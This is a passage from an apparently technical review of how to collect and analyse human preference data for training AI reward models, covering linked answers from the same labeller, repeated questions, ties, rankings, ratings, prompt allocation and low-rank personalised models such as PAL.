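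These are upper bounds, and the row for the second moment shows how loose they can be. Both columns in that row describe the same data, two answers per person, yet one guarantee requires over 500,000 times as many people as the other. Estimating high moments from two answers per person may take far fewer people than the bound. It is still likely to take many, because fine patterns have only a weak effect on single answers. In ten dimensions, the constant μ for a third-degree pattern is one-eleventh of that for a first-degree pattern, and a signal 11 times weaker takes about 121 times as many people to measure equally well.

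A narrower question needs far fewer people. Suppose a developer wants the mean square of people's utilities for one response whose feature vector has length 1. If people never slip, scoring each answer as +1 or −1 and using the same product trick in ten dimensions gives a standard error of at most about 1.5/√n, so about 5,600 people bring it down to 0.02. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, it takes about 25,000. The error has to be this small because the mean square would be only 0.1 if people's weights pointed evenly in all directions.

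Aims built on the moments can require much more data. Ge and colleagues' bound for average utility minus one standard deviation grows with √ε, because a small error in a variance near zero becomes a large error in the standard deviation. By the same rough accounting, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions would take about 1.1 billion people. Choosing a set of responses so that each person likes at least one is harder still. With ten features and a tolerated loss of 0.1, their approach uses about 200 moments, up to a constant. They list finding aims that work with few moments as an open problem.

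### Correlated tastes in sushi and films

The limits of single comparisons extend beyond the linear model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) treats people's utilities for a fixed list of responses as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which liking one response can go with liking or disliking another. The paper proves that infinitely many sets of correlations fit any table of pairwise win rates. For example, if all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) likewise argues that training on binary comparisons is not enough when labellers' types are hidden.

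To reveal the correlations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ask each person to pick the best of three responses, so that one person weighs all three together. With m responses, their estimator needs on the order of m²/ε² such choices, and no method can scale much better with m and ε. Their bound on the number of choices also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Since three responses have six possible rankings, γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. This, too, is an upper bound, so it gives little indication of how many choices are typically needed.

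Their experiments indicate how large the gain is in practice. The models were given a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. In simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained on choices from three items was right 79% of the time. On a dataset in which everyone ranked the same ten or so kinds of sushi, the figures were 65% and 68%, compared with 66% for a standard model without correlations. On jokes and films, the model trained on choices from three did about as well as the standard one.

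Popularity explains most choices in these datasets, so knowing the correlations does little to help predict a single choice. But the correlations can change which options belong together on a menu. The standard model's best pair of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The correlated model's best pair was ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which divides people and appeals more to those who don't care for tuna. More people found their favourite on the correlated model's menu.

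### Repeating the same comparison

A second answer can also go to the same question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use such repeats to separate lasting differences between people from momentary noise. They code a pick of one response as +1 and of the other as −1. Each person has an average answer over many imagined repeats, and the variance of these personal averages across the population is τ, the lasting disagreement. They prove that

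$$\tau = 2\,(\text{disagreement between two people} - \text{disagreement with oneself}).$$

In the earlier case, where labellers prefer a secular response 60 to 40, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If the labellers form two firm camps, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.96. If everyone leans slightly towards the secular response, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and τ is 0. Clayton and colleagues found an average self-contradiction rate of 23% in survey experiments, which would put τ at 0.5 here.

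If people's votes differ because of noise, a developer should collect more votes and fit a pooled model, but if the disagreement is lasting, the developer has reason to personalise responses or offer several. Anonymous votes can't show which situation applies, however many there are. Even repeat votes from the same person can't distinguish someone who finds the two responses equally good and picks at random from someone who answers carelessly.

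Only some people need to answer twice. Saravanan and colleagues envisage a large pool of anonymous labels and a smaller calibration group that repeats some questions. If the pool establishes the overall split, 100 people who repeat a question are enough to estimate its τ with a standard error of at most 0.1.

Average utility demands more repeats than τ does. Aiyer and Shao recover it by writing each person's utility difference as a series. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their utility difference is

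$$u(A)-u(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term pᵏ is the chance that the person picks A k times in a row, so with d repeats per person, an analyst can estimate the first d terms directly and average them over the population. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 0.8. A wins most of the votes, although B is better by 0.08 on average. Repeating the comparison with the same person can correct this reversal. With β = 5 and unlimited people, A's estimated lead changes with the number of repeats as follows:

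| Answers per person | Estimated lead of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.012 |
| 12 | −0.001 |
| 30 | −0.041 |
| Unlimited | −0.080 |

The estimate doesn't favour B until everyone has answered 12 times, and after 30 answers each it has recovered only half of B's lead. People who strongly prefer B pick it 98% of the time, so the strength of their preference shows only in how rarely they pick the other option, and measuring that takes many answers from each person.

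Several of Aiyer and Shao's methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, where Δ is again the smallest gap between two models, and no method can do better. This limit holds because the probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. If two populations' values of p share the first d moments, every such sequence is equally likely in both. But log(p/(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial, so its average can differ between the two populations, even in sign.

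The constant in front of the logarithm depends heavily on β. According to their lower bound, when Δ is already small, making it ten times smaller adds fewer than two repeats at β = 1 but nearly 14 at β = 5.

How an analyst combines the repeats also matters. The obvious approach, which is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, limit it to the possible range, and average the results, needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats because cutting off extreme estimates biases them towards zero. Aiyer and Shao fix this by replacing the logarithms in the estimate with harmonic numbers, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. Someone who picks A in all four repeats then contributes (H₄ − H₀)/β, or about 2.08/β, instead of an infinite estimate.

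A method named after Russian roulette also reduces the average burden. It draws a random number of repeats for each person, usually small, and gives extra weight to the later terms from the few people who answer many times. The expected number of answers per person then remains constant as Δ shrinks. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it stayed between 1 and 2.24. A few people are still assigned many repeats, but they can stop as soon as they give two different answers, because all later terms are then zero. The number of people needed still grows roughly as 1/Δ².

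### When people copy their first answer

All these results assume that a person answers a repeated question afresh each time. Someone who remembers the question may give the same answer again to save effort or appear consistent. Gölz and colleagues' model allows for this by letting one person's answers to a repeated question be perfectly correlated.

When people copy their first answer instead of judging again, momentary noise can look like a firm preference. If everyone tossed a coin the first time and then stuck to the result, nobody would contradict themselves, and Saravanan and colleagues' formula would imply two groups with firm, opposing preferences. With complete copying in the example with A and B, Aiyer and Shao's estimator would keep A ahead however often people answered. A's estimated lead after 12 answers would be 0.044, about three times the lead after one.

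People are less likely to copy their earlier choice when repeats are far apart and hard to recognise. Clayton and colleagues' respondents, who reported noticing no repeats, contradicted themselves often enough to show that they weren't just copying. But they were comparing short tables of attributes, and a striking response to a question about grief is easier to remember. Swapping the order of the two responses exposes one kind of false consistency, because someone who always picks the response on the left will then contradict themselves.

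Asking two different questions, as Ge and colleagues propose, rules out copying, but the same habit can still affect both answers. If somebody picks the longer response whenever they are too tired to read, their linked answers will show a stable taste for length. The choices can't establish whether that counts as a preference or an error.

### Putting linked answers to use in training

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to adjust direct preference optimization. Standard training treats the share of people who pick A as if it came from one person with the average preference. Let h be the average difference in utility between A and B, with β absorbed into its scale, and V the variance of that difference across people. A closer approximation to the share is

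$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

In the example where A wins 53.6% of the votes, h is −0.4, which on its own predicts that A wins 40%. Including the true variance of 8.64 raises the prediction to 61%. The correction rightly puts A ahead, but the prediction is now too high because preferences vary too widely for a local approximation to be accurate.

Shirali and colleagues prove that nearly all practical learning methods are unable to estimate V from anonymous data. Pairs of judgments from the same person make an approximate estimate possible. To get this estimate, the researchers train a model to predict the chance that one person gives a particular pair of answers to two questions, then apply it to the case where both questions are the same. Nobody has to answer a question twice, which avoids the copying problem if the model generalises well.

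The estimate of V is approximate, because strong preferences all push choice probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes them look more alike than they are. In the example, even a perfect model of the joint answers would give an estimate of 3.1 for V instead of 8.64. The corrected prediction for A would then be 47%, about halfway between the uncorrected prediction and the true figure.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user. Standard training favoured compromise responses in the middle, although responses at either side had higher average utility. Corrected training favoured those responses instead, and did so more clearly when the researchers made the correction stronger than recommended in theory. They did not test it on a language model, so whether it helps there is unknown.

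Collecting linked answers doesn't help if the aggregation rule ignores the links. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound on distortion, about β/2 for large β, still holds with two or more comparisons per person for a broad class of rules. If one of m responses loses to every other by majority vote, a rule in this class chooses it with probability at most 1/m. The class includes standard reward modelling and Nash learning.

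The proof reuses the population in which a fifth of people love one special response and everyone else mildly prefers any of the others. A tiny change in the group sizes makes the special response narrowly lose every contest, though its average utility is still by far the highest. Rules in the class will then almost never choose it. Most social choice theorists think it is good for a rule to reject a response that loses every contest, so here the usual idea of a fair vote conflicts with maximising average utility.

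A rule outside this class could use the links, but two answers may still be too few. With β = 5, about 31% of people would pick the special response in both of two comparisons with ordinary ones, against 25% if everyone chose at random. That shows strong disagreement about the special response. But the figure would also be 31% if a fifth of people hated the special response and everyone else mildly preferred it, and then it would be the worst choice. Three linked answers would separate the two cases, since 24% of people would pick the special response all three times if a minority loved it and 19% if a minority hated it. This doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the designer can ask about any combination of features, not just responses on a fixed list.

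### Recording which answers belong together

None of these methods works on data that don't show which answers came from the same person. Recording this takes almost no effort during collection, but analysts usually can't recover it later. Any two answers from the same person form a pair, so a dataset that links them contains more pairs than its per-person budget suggests. The median PRISM participant gave 19 comparisons, which make 171 pairs, though these pairs overlap and provide far less information than 171 pairs from different people. Chatbot Arena visitors who vote only once contribute nothing to estimates of spread.

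A random code attached to each person's answers is enough for everything described here, so names aren't needed, but the code doesn't make the answers anonymous. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form over a million patterns. If 1,500 people answered the same 20 evenly split and unrelated questions, we would expect only about one pair to give identical answers. Someone who already knew a few of a person's opinions could often find the rest, which might concern religion, politics or health. When people write their own prompts, the text may identify them from even fewer answers.

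A platform could reduce this risk by publishing each person's answers in separate pairs, with a new random code for every pair. Two yes-or-no answers form only four patterns, so each pair would look like many others. The pairs would still support estimates of the second moment and Shirali and colleagues' correction. But outside analysts couldn't cap prolific labellers or calculate proper margins of error, unless the platform did this before publication. They would also lose the longer runs of answers that Aiyer and Shao's methods need. Alternatively, the platform could keep full links only for a calibration group that has agreed to it, and publish everyone else's answers without links.

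## Comparisons, rankings, ratings and graded answers

Most of the effort in a judgment goes into reading. After reading a prompt and two long responses, a person could spend a few more seconds and say more than which one is better. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about long videos, books and generated texts, which take little effort to rate once someone has watched or read them.

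| Format | What the labeller does | What it adds to a plain choice | Extra effort | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two responses | – | – | Hides indifference and strength of feeling |
| Choice with a "no preference" option | Picks one or declines | How many people have no preference | Almost none | Gives people who haven't read the responses a way out |
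| Strength of preference | Says whether the preference is slight or strong | Some of how much people care | A few seconds | "Strong" means different things to different people |
| Ranking | Puts three or more responses in order | Which preferences go together in one person | More reading, then sorting | One habit can decide several places at once |
| Rating | Scores each response | Whether a response is good or bad in itself | A few seconds per response | People use scales differently, and scores bunch at the top |

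### When neither response is better

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers pick the secular response to grief and 40 the religious one, and the interface offers no other answer. Some of them may have had no preference and picked one anyway. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such people toss a fair coin, and work out what the votes leave open. Let v be the winner's lead, here 0.2, a the share of answers with no real preference behind them, and τ the lasting disagreement between people. The votes fit every combination with

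$$a \le 1 - v, \qquad \tau \le 1 - a - v^2.$$

The share without a preference could therefore be anything from 0 to 80%. Three very different populations fit the same vote.

| Population behind a 60–40 vote | Share who change their answer on a repeat | Answers with a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 0% | 60 secular, 40 religious |
| 100 people with the same slight lean | 48% | 60 secular, 40 religious |
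| 20 people who firmly prefer the secular response and 80 with no preference | 40% | 20 secular, 80 no preference |

In the first population, a policy that gives the religious response four times in ten serves 40 people. In the third, nobody wants it.

Repeating a question to the same person can distinguish firm camps from a slight lean, which a "no preference" option can't do, but it can't distinguish noise from indifference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining v, τ and a requires both repeats and abstentions. Abstentions are easier to use than repeats. With 100 answers, the standard error of a is at most five percentage points.

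They also simulated a developer deciding whether to average out the noise, personalise, or ask something else. A rule based on forced choices alone did about as well as chance, and only a rule that used both kinds of extra answer reliably made all three decisions correctly. The simulated labellers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not how real people use the option.

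People without a preference may not split evenly between two responses. If they choose the longer response 60% of the time, 100 people with no preference can produce a 60–40 vote. A "no preference" answer can mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that the labeller doesn't know enough to judge. Saravanan and colleagues treat these as one category, whereas Chatbot Arena at least separates ties from "both are bad".

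The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend it to include them and build a version of direct preference optimization on the result. One simple extension of this kind uses

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y)) - \delta\big),$$

with the same formula for y over x, and leaves the remaining probability for ties. If β(u(x) − u(y)) and δ are both 0.4, 50% of people pick x, 31% pick y and 19% call it a tie. If the gap grows to 2, ties fall to 8%. A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small, and a forced choice turns that evidence into noise.

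### How strong a preference is

In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 0.8, with utilities between 0 and 1. If nobody answers by mistake, a plain choice shows only the 60–40 split, so A's average lead could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. If people also say whether their preference is slight or strong, where strong means at least 0.6, all of A's supporters answer "slight" and all of B's answer "strong". This narrows the range to −0.4 to 0.12. B looks like the better response, but one extra answer about one pair doesn't settle it. Even a rough measure of strength is useful, because standard fitting can give strong preferences too little influence, as *The Sign Estimator* also shows.

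Asking different people about different pairs can reveal far more. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, while plain comparisons need two. In their linear model, someone with weights θ says they strongly prefer the first response when θ·q ≥ g, where q is again the difference in features and g is a threshold between 0 and 1.

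In the previous section's example, one town is split over whether responses should be religious and the other over whether they should be detailed. Every plain comparison splits both towns 50–50, because two people with opposite weights always cancel out. A graded question can distinguish the towns. If people are asked whether they strongly prefer a response that is more religious and equally detailed, with q = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, half of the first town says yes and nobody in the second does. In any pair of people with opposite weights, one says yes to a graded question if the difference matters enough to them, and otherwise neither does.

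The proof recovers the moments one at a time, using every moment below order r to find the moment of order r. The analyst multiplies each answer by r copies of q and averages the results. This average equals the moment of order r times a number that depends on g, plus terms made of lower moments. The analyst subtracts those terms and divides by the number, which must not be zero. For each order, the number is zero at only finitely many thresholds, so almost every threshold identifies all the moments. Every threshold between 0 and 1 identifies the first two.

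One example of these exceptions has two features and a threshold of exactly 0.5, so people say yes if their weights point within 60 degrees of the question. Suppose there are three equal groups whose weights point 120 degrees apart. Exactly one group says yes to each question, leaving aside questions exactly on a boundary. Rotating all the weights by 60 degrees changes the groups' tastes, but each question still gets a yes from a third of people.

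Near such a blind spot, the analyst divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies sampling error. Ge and colleagues have no bound on how close a given threshold is to a blind spot, so they don't prove how large a sample graded answers require. A rough calculation suggests that the number is manageable for the second moment, at least. With ten features, people whose weights point evenly in all directions, and the best threshold, about 0.45, some 6,400 people who give one graded answer each determine the mean square utility of a response as precisely as 5,600 people who give two plain comparisons each. With a threshold of 0.8, hardly anyone says "strongly", and the same precision requires about 54,000 people.

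These figures, like the theorem, assume that labellers make no mistakes and all mean the same thing by "strongly". The second assumption is implausible. If religious labellers say "strongly" more readily than secular ones, an analyst will mistake a difference in how they use the word for a difference in how much they care. The designer must control the size of the difference between two responses as well as its direction.

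### Strength signals in real data

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid a common scale by comparing a person's answers only with that person's other answers. Their method can use any sign of strength, such as response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more. It sorts one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then fits a reward model to that order. For two comparisons with fitted gaps s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), the order has probability

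$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

Suppose the two gaps are 1.7 and 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 0.42 if the faster choice has the larger gap and 0.17 if the slower one does, so training favours the first assignment. A Bradley–Terry fit would give both assignments the same probability. When someone has given only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, and their response time has no effect.

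In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses and four people judged each pair. The workers also had to state how strong their preference was, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured any link between response time and strength of preference. In the data that Xing analysed, where people only had to choose between rotated bars, response times carried some information about the gap.

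Using workers' stated strength of preference, recorded as "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four workers raised it by 3.0 points. But measuring agreement takes four workers per pair, so it doesn't get more information from each worker. Agreement also depends on how many people share a preference, so four people will often agree even when their preference is mild.

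### Three or more responses at once

Suppose people rank three responses to a prompt: a religious one (A), a neutral one (B) and a secular one (C). In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, even though nobody in the first population ranks the neutral response highest and a third of people in the second do.

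Chidambaram and colleagues prove that rankings of three responses can identify hidden types of labeller that binary choices can't. A ranking of three combines three comparisons by the same person, so it works like the linked answers in the previous section. The comparisons stay linked even when a publisher removes everyone's identifiers, because the ranking is kept whole.

People don't have to give the full order. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that

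$$P(A \text{ over } B \text{ over } C) = P(B \text{ over } C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three}),$$

since anyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or puts A above it. In the first population this gives 50% − 0 = 50%, and in the second 50% − 33% = 17%. Some labellers can therefore compare pairs while others pick the best of three.

The usual way to fit such picks discards this information. It extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that the ratio between two responses' shares doesn't depend on which other responses are shown. Suppose half of people want a religious response and half a secular one, and the labeller sees one secular response and two nearly identical religious ones. The model predicts that two-thirds will pick a religious response, because each response ties with each of the others in pairwise comparisons. In reality only half will, because the two religious responses split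 the same half of the votes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite the classic version of this example, about red and blue buses.

Ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Six separate answers can form 64 patterns, and only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. A single habit can also decide several comparisons. For example, someone who always ranks the longest response first gives it three wins. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model, shuffling the comparisons from all the rankings together made the model overfit in a single pass over the data, so the researchers kept the comparisons from each ranking in the same batch.

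The value of a ranking can be estimated by treating it as a series of picks: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Under the extended Bradley–Terry model, a pick from m evenly matched responses gives information about their average scores in proportion to 1 − 1/m. A ranking of four is then worth

$$\frac{3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2}{1/2} \approx 3.8$$

comparisons by different people. Picking only the best of four is worth 1.5.

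Kompatscher and colleagues ran into the same problem when they let people compare groups of robot videos. Preferring a group of five clips to a group of four implies 20 pairwise preferences. Training on all of them often left the robot stuck with poor behaviour, so the system used only as many pairs as the larger group had clips, in this case five.

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning tried the interface on a simulated hopping robot. They spent 21 minutes comparing groups and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They gave more preferences when comparing groups and made slightly fewer mistakes, 10.8% against 12.8%. The robots trained from group comparisons scored 61% higher on average, but with ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. In a separate simulation with equal numbers of preferences, group comparisons suggested by the system gave worse results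 than single pairs, so their advantage came from the larger number of preferences.

This probably would not carry over to language models. Participants' answers could be wrong only because the researchers had told them what to prefer, distance first and then height. People can also take in several short clips almost at a glance, but not several long texts, and even with clips, participants found the group interface more mentally demanding.

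### Scores for single responses

Ratings can show that both responses are terrible, which a comparison can't. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of baseline quality. Good and superb responses both easily beat that baseline, so ratings distinguish poorly between them, especially when both have the maximum score, and a direct comparison works better.

Fageot and colleagues simulated scoring 100 items under a fixed budget. When a rating and a comparison cost the same, comparisons did only slightly better. The researchers then looked for conditions in which using both would work better than using either alone. In these simulations, a comparison cost as much as three or eight ratings, a few items were far better or worse than the rest, and errors about the best items counted most. They collected ratings first and used them to choose which items to compare.

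The mixture performed best in every such test. In one version, it raised a weighted correlation with the true scores from about 0.6 to over 0.9, and spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well. But that budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item. All the simulated answers also came from a single set of true scores and a single baseline, so the result doesn't show how to handle disagreement.

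Some labellers rate more harshly than others, so a single low rating could reflect a poor response or a harsh labeller. If the same person rates two responses to the same prompt, their harshness cancels out in the difference. PRISM collected ratings this way. When harshness varies between people as much as all other noise combined, having the same person rate both responses halves the variance of the estimated gap, compared with the same number of ratings from separate people. The size of the difference is also a rough sign of how strongly the person prefers one response, but some people use the whole scale and others only a small part of it.

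### What an hour of reading buys

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to read a prompt and 30 seconds to read each response, then 5 seconds to choose between two responses, 10 seconds to pick the best of four, or 20 seconds to rank all four.

| Task | Time per prompt | Prompts per hour | Worth per hour in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 85 seconds | 42 | 42 |
| Choose between two and state strength | 90 seconds | 40 | 40, plus strength |
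| Pick the best of four | 150 seconds | 24 | 36 |
| Rank four | 160 seconds | 22 | 86 |

The times are invented, but the pattern holds whenever reading takes most of the time. Ranking four responses gives about twice as much information about the responses as choosing between pairs, but covers only half as many prompts. Picking the best of four gives less information than pairs and covers fewer prompts, so it makes sense mainly for learning which preferences go together. Rankings look much better when the prompt is a long document. If it takes five minutes to read, an hour covers about ten prompts with pairs and eight with rankings, but the rankings give as much information as 31 comparisons instead of ten.

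When prompts are short, the choice between rankings and paired comparisons depends on the aim. Rankings are better for finding the best response to a few important prompts. For learning how people feel about religious responses in general, 42 prompts with two responses each may be more useful than 22 with four, because judgments about the same prompt tend to be alike. A "no preference" option is worth adding in either case, since it takes almost no time. For visitors who give one answer and leave, a ranking of three shows which preferences go together without relying on everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly" or "seven out of ten."

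## Choosing which prompts each person judges and predicting the rest

A developer who can collect 6,000 judgments could get one on each of 6,000 prompts or ten on each of 600. The first plan covers ten times as many prompts, but only the second shows how much people disagree about each one.

Suppose people pick the more secular of two responses 60% of the time on average, but this share varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If every judgment comes from a different person, the plans compare as follows.

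| Prompts | Judges per prompt | Standard error of the average share | Standard error for one prompt with a true share of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 46 points |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.7 points | 32 points |
| 600 | 10 | 1.0 points | 14 points |
| 60 | 100 | 2.6 points | 5 points |

The 14 points for ten judges come from √(0.7 × 0.3/10). Even when opinion is evenly split, ten judges divide 7–3 or more unequally about a third of the time. The plan with 600 prompts therefore measures the general level of disagreement well but identifies divisive prompts poorly. Two judges per prompt are enough to measure the general level alone. With 3,000 prompts, the share of pairs who disagree has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the average share is almost as precise as with 6,000.

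The best plan also depends on what the data are for. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests that compared two models with human raters. One model's answers had the same spread as people's, and the other's were a noisier copy. When the test counted how often a model matched the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item usually worked best. When it compared whole distributions of answers, 40 to 240 did. On data about chatbot safety, the test based on the most common answer took 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation, and the test based on distributions took 500, with 80 per conversation.

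Collecting eighty ratings per conversation leaves only about six conversations. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally noisy on every item, but a real model may do badly on only a few subjects, which six conversations would probably miss. The simulation also treats all ratings as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In one dataset, the same raters had judged each batch of 20 comments for toxicity. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

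Each extra judge on the same item helps less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted how an annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue. In three datasets, a second label from another annotator improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first.

Some projects collect overlapping judgments and then discard the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. If annotators had only chosen between two responses, this rule would make every sample with five annotations look unanimous, because at least three of the five choices would match. The annotators also rated the strength of their preferences, so the effect on the real data is weaker, but the rule still hides minority views.

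Community Alignment combines the two plans. Zhang and colleagues used preset prompts to measure disagreement among annotators, and also let annotators write their own prompts to cover what people really ask.

### Why people should share some prompts

Ana picks the secular response to eight of her ten prompts, and Ben to five of his. If they judged different prompts, Ana may be more secular than Ben, or her prompts may have had better secular responses. To separate these explanations, an analyst can give each person i a leaning aᵢ and each prompt j a pull bⱼ:

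$$P(i \text{ picks the secular response to } j) = \sigma(a_i + b_j).$$

Suppose one group of people judges one set of prompts and a second group judges another. Adding 1 to every a in the first group and subtracting 1 from every b in its set changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of data can put the two groups on the same scale. Having both groups judge a few of the same prompts solves this, because each shared prompt has only one b. These prompts have to work the same way in both groups, which they may not if the groups read them in different languages.

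Five shared prompts give only a rough estimate of one person's leanings but a good estimate of a group's. If two groups of 300 people answer the same five, and each person's answers correlate at 0.2, the difference between the groups' shares of secular answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The shared prompts should be ones that divide people, because a prompt on which 95% agree gives about a fifth as much information about people's leanings as one that splits them evenly.

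Shared prompts also show which views go together. If 500 people each judge 12 of 600 prompts at random, they cover at most 33,000 of the nearly 180,000 possible pairs of prompts, so for most pairs nobody has judged both. If four of the 12 prompts are the same for everyone, all 500 people judge both prompts in each of the six pairs those four form.

### Filling in the missing answers

Those 500 people fill 6,000 cells of a table with 300,000. Predicting the other 98% is hopeless unless the table has some structure. The usual assumption is that a small number K of shared preference patterns lies behind everyone's answers, and that each person is a mixture of them. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. If pattern k favours the first response to prompt j by gₖⱼ, and person i gives that pattern the weight wᵢₖ, then

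$$\text{log-odds that } i \text{ picks the first response to } j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_{kj}.$$

With two patterns, the table has about 2,200 unknown numbers instead of 300,000. Suppose someone has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on patterns that favour a response by 1.5 and −0.5. The log-odds that they pick that response are 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that they pick it, even if they have never seen the prompt.

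Embeddings extend this to prompts that nobody has judged. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the LoRe method, in which person i's score for a response with features φ is φᵀVwᵢ. This is Ge and colleagues' linear utility with θ = Vwᵢ. The D × K matrix V is the same for everyone. With D = 4,000 features and K = 5 patterns, a person's answers have to determine only the five numbers in wᵢ instead of 4,000.

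### PAL step by step

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model of this kind. In one version, a pretrained model turns the prompt and the responses into embeddings, and a shared network maps the responses into a space where those that people find similar are close together. For each of K prototypes, which are typical kinds of user, another network turns the prompt into an ideal response in the same space. A person's ideal response is a weighted average of the prototypes' ideals. The model predicts that the person is more likely to pick the response closer to that ideal.

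Training starts from random values. For each comparison in a batch, the algorithm computes the person's ideal answer and checks whether the response they picked is closer to it than the other response. It then adjusts all the parts together to reduce the errors. It uses everyone's comparisons to adjust the shared networks, but only a person's own comparisons to adjust their weights. When a new person arrives, the algorithm keeps the networks fixed and fits only that person's weights, which amount to a single number if there are two prototypes.

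Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, using labels in which a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted new people's choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. An earlier personalised method got about 55% for new people, because it treated them all alike. PAL did better than earlier methods after two comparisons per person, and after 20 it was about as accurate for new people as for those in the training data. In a separate simulation with more varied tastes, PAL needed about 40 comparisons per person to reach this parity.

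When there are only two kinds of people, a few answers are enough to tell which kind someone probably is. Suppose 40% prefer short summaries, the rest prefer long ones, and everyone chooses against their own preference 15% of the time. Someone who picks a short summary once has a 79% chance of being in the group that prefers them, and someone who does so twice has a 96% chance. Real preferences don't divide so neatly. On a dataset of real choices between AI-generated images, PAL predicted 70.5% correctly and the best earlier model 68.0%. But Chen and colleagues note that PAL beat that model even with a single prototype, so the gain there doesn't come from distinguishing between people. They suggest that strict instructions to labellers and a few prolific users had made the data too uniform.

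They also prove a bound for new people. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{t}},$$

where n people each gave t comparisons in training and a new person also gives t. The second term depends on K but not on D, so a new person's share of the work is small. The first term is the cost of learning the shared parts, and it becomes small only when n is well above D². With 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 people. The personal burden falls because the crowd carries most of it.

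*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), that works without records of who made which comparison. For each comparison, P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers a few questions, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that fit the answers. In simulated driving, reaching, walking and kitchen tasks, it predicted new users' choices better than an earlier method that requires those records. Kalra and colleagues did not test it on language models.

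This success is compatible with Ge and colleagues' proof that single anonymous answers can't show how preferences vary, because P3L's directions come mostly from the options, not from the choices. If someone had picked the other option, the difference would change sign, but its product with itself, which determines the spread, would stay the same. Choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts. P3L therefore learns how the options differ, but it needs the new user's own answers to determine which differences matter to them.

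### How common patterns hide small groups

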